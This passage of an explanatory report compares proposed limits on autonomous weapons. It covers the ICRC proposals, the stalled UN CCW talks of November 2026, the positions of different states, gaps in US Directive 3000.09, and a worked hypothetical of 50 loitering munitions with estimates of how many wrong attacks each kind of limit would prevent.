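The last of these could help most with a fault that many weapons share, because all the other units could learn from a near miss in one. The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law. But the committee wants the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office that would have to check them by two-thirds.

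### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, set out its position in May 2021. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants them to ban autonomous weapons that target people. For all others, it proposes a combination of limits:

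- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use
- on the situations of use, for example only places without civilians or civilian objects
- on how people and machines work together, so that people can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it.

The law of war requires people to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC reasons that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know at launch exactly what it will strike, when or where, so this judgement has to cover everything the weapon might meet. The judgement becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches and the farther it flies.

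Suppose a commander sees no civilian vehicles in an area, but they enter at random, at an average of two an hour. The chance that none has entered is 72% after ten minutes and 2% after two hours. A short time limit therefore keeps the weapon working in roughly the conditions that the commander checked.

The ICRC's proposal does not specify limits in minutes, square kilometres or number of attacks. The same figures could hardly suit both a ship's missile defences on the open sea and a drone over a town, but without figures, users must rely heavily on their own judgement.

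### What the UN talks have produced

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose Amended Protocol II covers mines. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The expert group conducting the talks has already agreed on language much like the ICRC's. In its 2023 report, the group called on states, where necessary, to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The report is not binding, and "where necessary" lets each government decide when the limits apply.

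The convention's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference that could have turned such language into treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account is the most detailed one of how the text changed in the closed meetings:

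1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed.
2. On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
3. Supporters then gave up the commitment to a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding.
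5. By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final decision is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The work is to continue until 2028, and the experts are to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The words dropped in the last hours matter here because limits on time, area and scale are restrictions. The experts may still propose such limits, but the decision does not commit anyone to do so.

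UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons put political pressure on governments but do not bind them to limit any weapon. The Assembly votes by majority, so one country cannot block a resolution. In December 2024, it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that called for more consultations in New York. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in its disarmament committee for a further resolution, which urged the Geneva experts to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the five countries that voted against it.

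### Who wants binding limits, and who does not

More than 100 countries pushed for a binding agreement, and Russia, the United States and Israel opposed it, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan have been among the most active supporters. Their main reasons are the danger to civilians and the belief that a person should decide when to use force. They also point out that weapons using AI are already in combat in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In September 2025, 42 countries told the expert group in a joint statement that its draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

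Russia has long argued that the existing law of war is enough and that there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. American officials have also preferred to rely on existing law, national policies and voluntary commitments. They argue that a treaty could prevent militaries from developing more accurate weapons that harm fewer civilians. Both countries are building autonomous weapons, so they also have the most to lose from strict limits.

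China has supported a ban in principle but defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon must be one that nobody can terminate once it has started. A manufacturer could escape that definition by adding an off switch, even one that would seldom work under jamming.

The Cove quotes the British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases describe how people should behave but don't specify how far a drone may fly.

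Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would prevent Russia or the United States from vetoing the text. But neither country has joined those bans, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not limit many of the weapons that most worry its supporters.

### What the rules leave open

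Under the directive, the commander and operators set the area a weapon searches. A commander who intends it to search a whole province for a day still complies. The senior officials who review the weapon can refuse to approve a design that permits such use, but the directive gives them no maximum size to apply. The ICRC's proposals would require the area to be small enough for a person to judge the effects of a specific attack, regardless of what the commander intends.

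The directive calls for appropriate safety in hardware and software, but it does not require the device that enforces the boundary to be independent of the weapon's main software. A reviewer could well insist on a separate limiter like NASA's, although a geofence that shares a processor with the autopilot could also satisfy the text if it passed the tests.

Ammunition has no cap either, though a commander could set a maximum number of attacks under the directive's "other relevant environmental and operational constraints." The ICRC's word "scale" could cover the number of attacks, the number of weapons, or both.

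The largest gap is that the directive requires a new review when a weapon's software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, but not when the number of weapons increases. If officials approve a munition when the army plans to buy 100, the army can later launch 10,000 without another review, even though 10,000 could do 100 times as much damage.

### Usefulness against predictability

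Commanders have good reason to object to tight limits, because the enemy moves. If a missile launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and a munition arrives half an hour after someone sees it, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. A permitted area of 200 square kilometres covers less than a sixth of that. An enemy who learns how long the munitions may search can also switch off a radar and wait until the search ends.

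Tight limits hinder a mission less if the radio link works, because an operator can extend them during the flight. The operator can't change them if the link is jammed. Autonomous weapons are most useful under jamming, so commanders will want to set generous limits before launch.

A weapon with no real limits is unpredictable for the side using it too. Commanders need to know where they can send troops and aircraft, and when an area will be safe again. A wider search also makes a wrong attack more likely, as Jacques's model of search munitions shows. The law of war already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, so a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon might strike may also be breaking the law by using it.

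The objection is a good reason not to write one small numerical limit into a treaty, but a much weaker reason to have no limit. Even under jamming, a commander can choose an area and a time before launch and accept that some targets will escape.

### Fifty munitions over one area

A hypothetical deployment shows how the rules differ. A commander launches 50 loitering munitions to find and destroy enemy air-defence radars in a 20-by-10-kilometre area over the next two hours. Nobody approves the individual targets. Each munition has one warhead, flies at 180 kilometres an hour and carries fuel for five hours.

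| Rule | What it would require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior approval of this type of munition, unless waived. Attacks only within the chosen area and two hours, otherwise the munition must stop or ask an operator | Whether 200 square kilometres or 50 munitions is too much, and what a munition does with its remaining fuel |
| Senate committee's draft | The same review, plus supervision, a means of ending attacks, manual control and records | How operators can supervise 50 munitions at once, or any under jamming |
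| ICRC proposals | Predictable effects, military targets only, and an area, duration and number small enough for a person to judge the attack. Supervision and a means of deactivation | The exact figures |
| UN decision of November 2026 | Nothing specific to autonomous weapons | All of the above, subject to the existing law of war |

The directive treats these munitions as autonomous because "enemy radars in this area" is a general class of targets. If an operator selected a particular group of radars instead, the munitions would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review.

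After two hours, each munition still has enough fuel to fly 540 kilometres. The directive allows the commander to load less fuel or use a timer that disarms the munition, but does not require either.

The Senate draft's rule on records is hard to apply to a weapon that destroys itself, because the weapon would have to transmit the reasons for its choice before impact. It cannot do that if the enemy is jamming the link.

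The ICRC's proposals would restrict this deployment the most. Air-defence radars are military by nature, so they would be acceptable targets. But an area of 200 square kilometres may well contain villages or an airport with a civilian radar, so the commander might have to divide the area or exclude parts of it. The requirement for supervision could rule out the mission under heavy jamming, which is partly why militaries resist a binding version.

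How much the time limit protects people depends on the fault. The next table gives the average number of wrong attacks by all 50 munitions, assuming they meet no real radars and never run out of false targets.

| Time allowed | Mild fault: each munition meets a false target every ten hours on average | Severe fault: each meets two an hour on average |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 2 | 32 |
| Two hours | 9 | 49 |
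| Five hours (no limit but fuel) | 20 | 50 |

The two-hour limit prevents more than half of the wrong attacks with the mild fault, but almost none with the severe fault. A limit on scale would do more against the severe fault. If the commander launched the munitions in groups of ten and people recognised the fault after the first group, it could cause at most ten wrong attacks.

The number of munitions also affects how well a limit on area prevents harm. If each munition scans a strip 500 metres wide, the 50 together can cover the whole area 45 times in two hours, while a single one cannot cover it even once. If a seeker has a 1% chance of mistaking a particular civilian radar for an enemy one on each pass, the chance of at least one mistake in 45 independent passes is 36%. An area limit that seems cautious for one munition can therefore be far too loose for 50. Of the four rules, only the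 ICRC's explicitly addresses scale.
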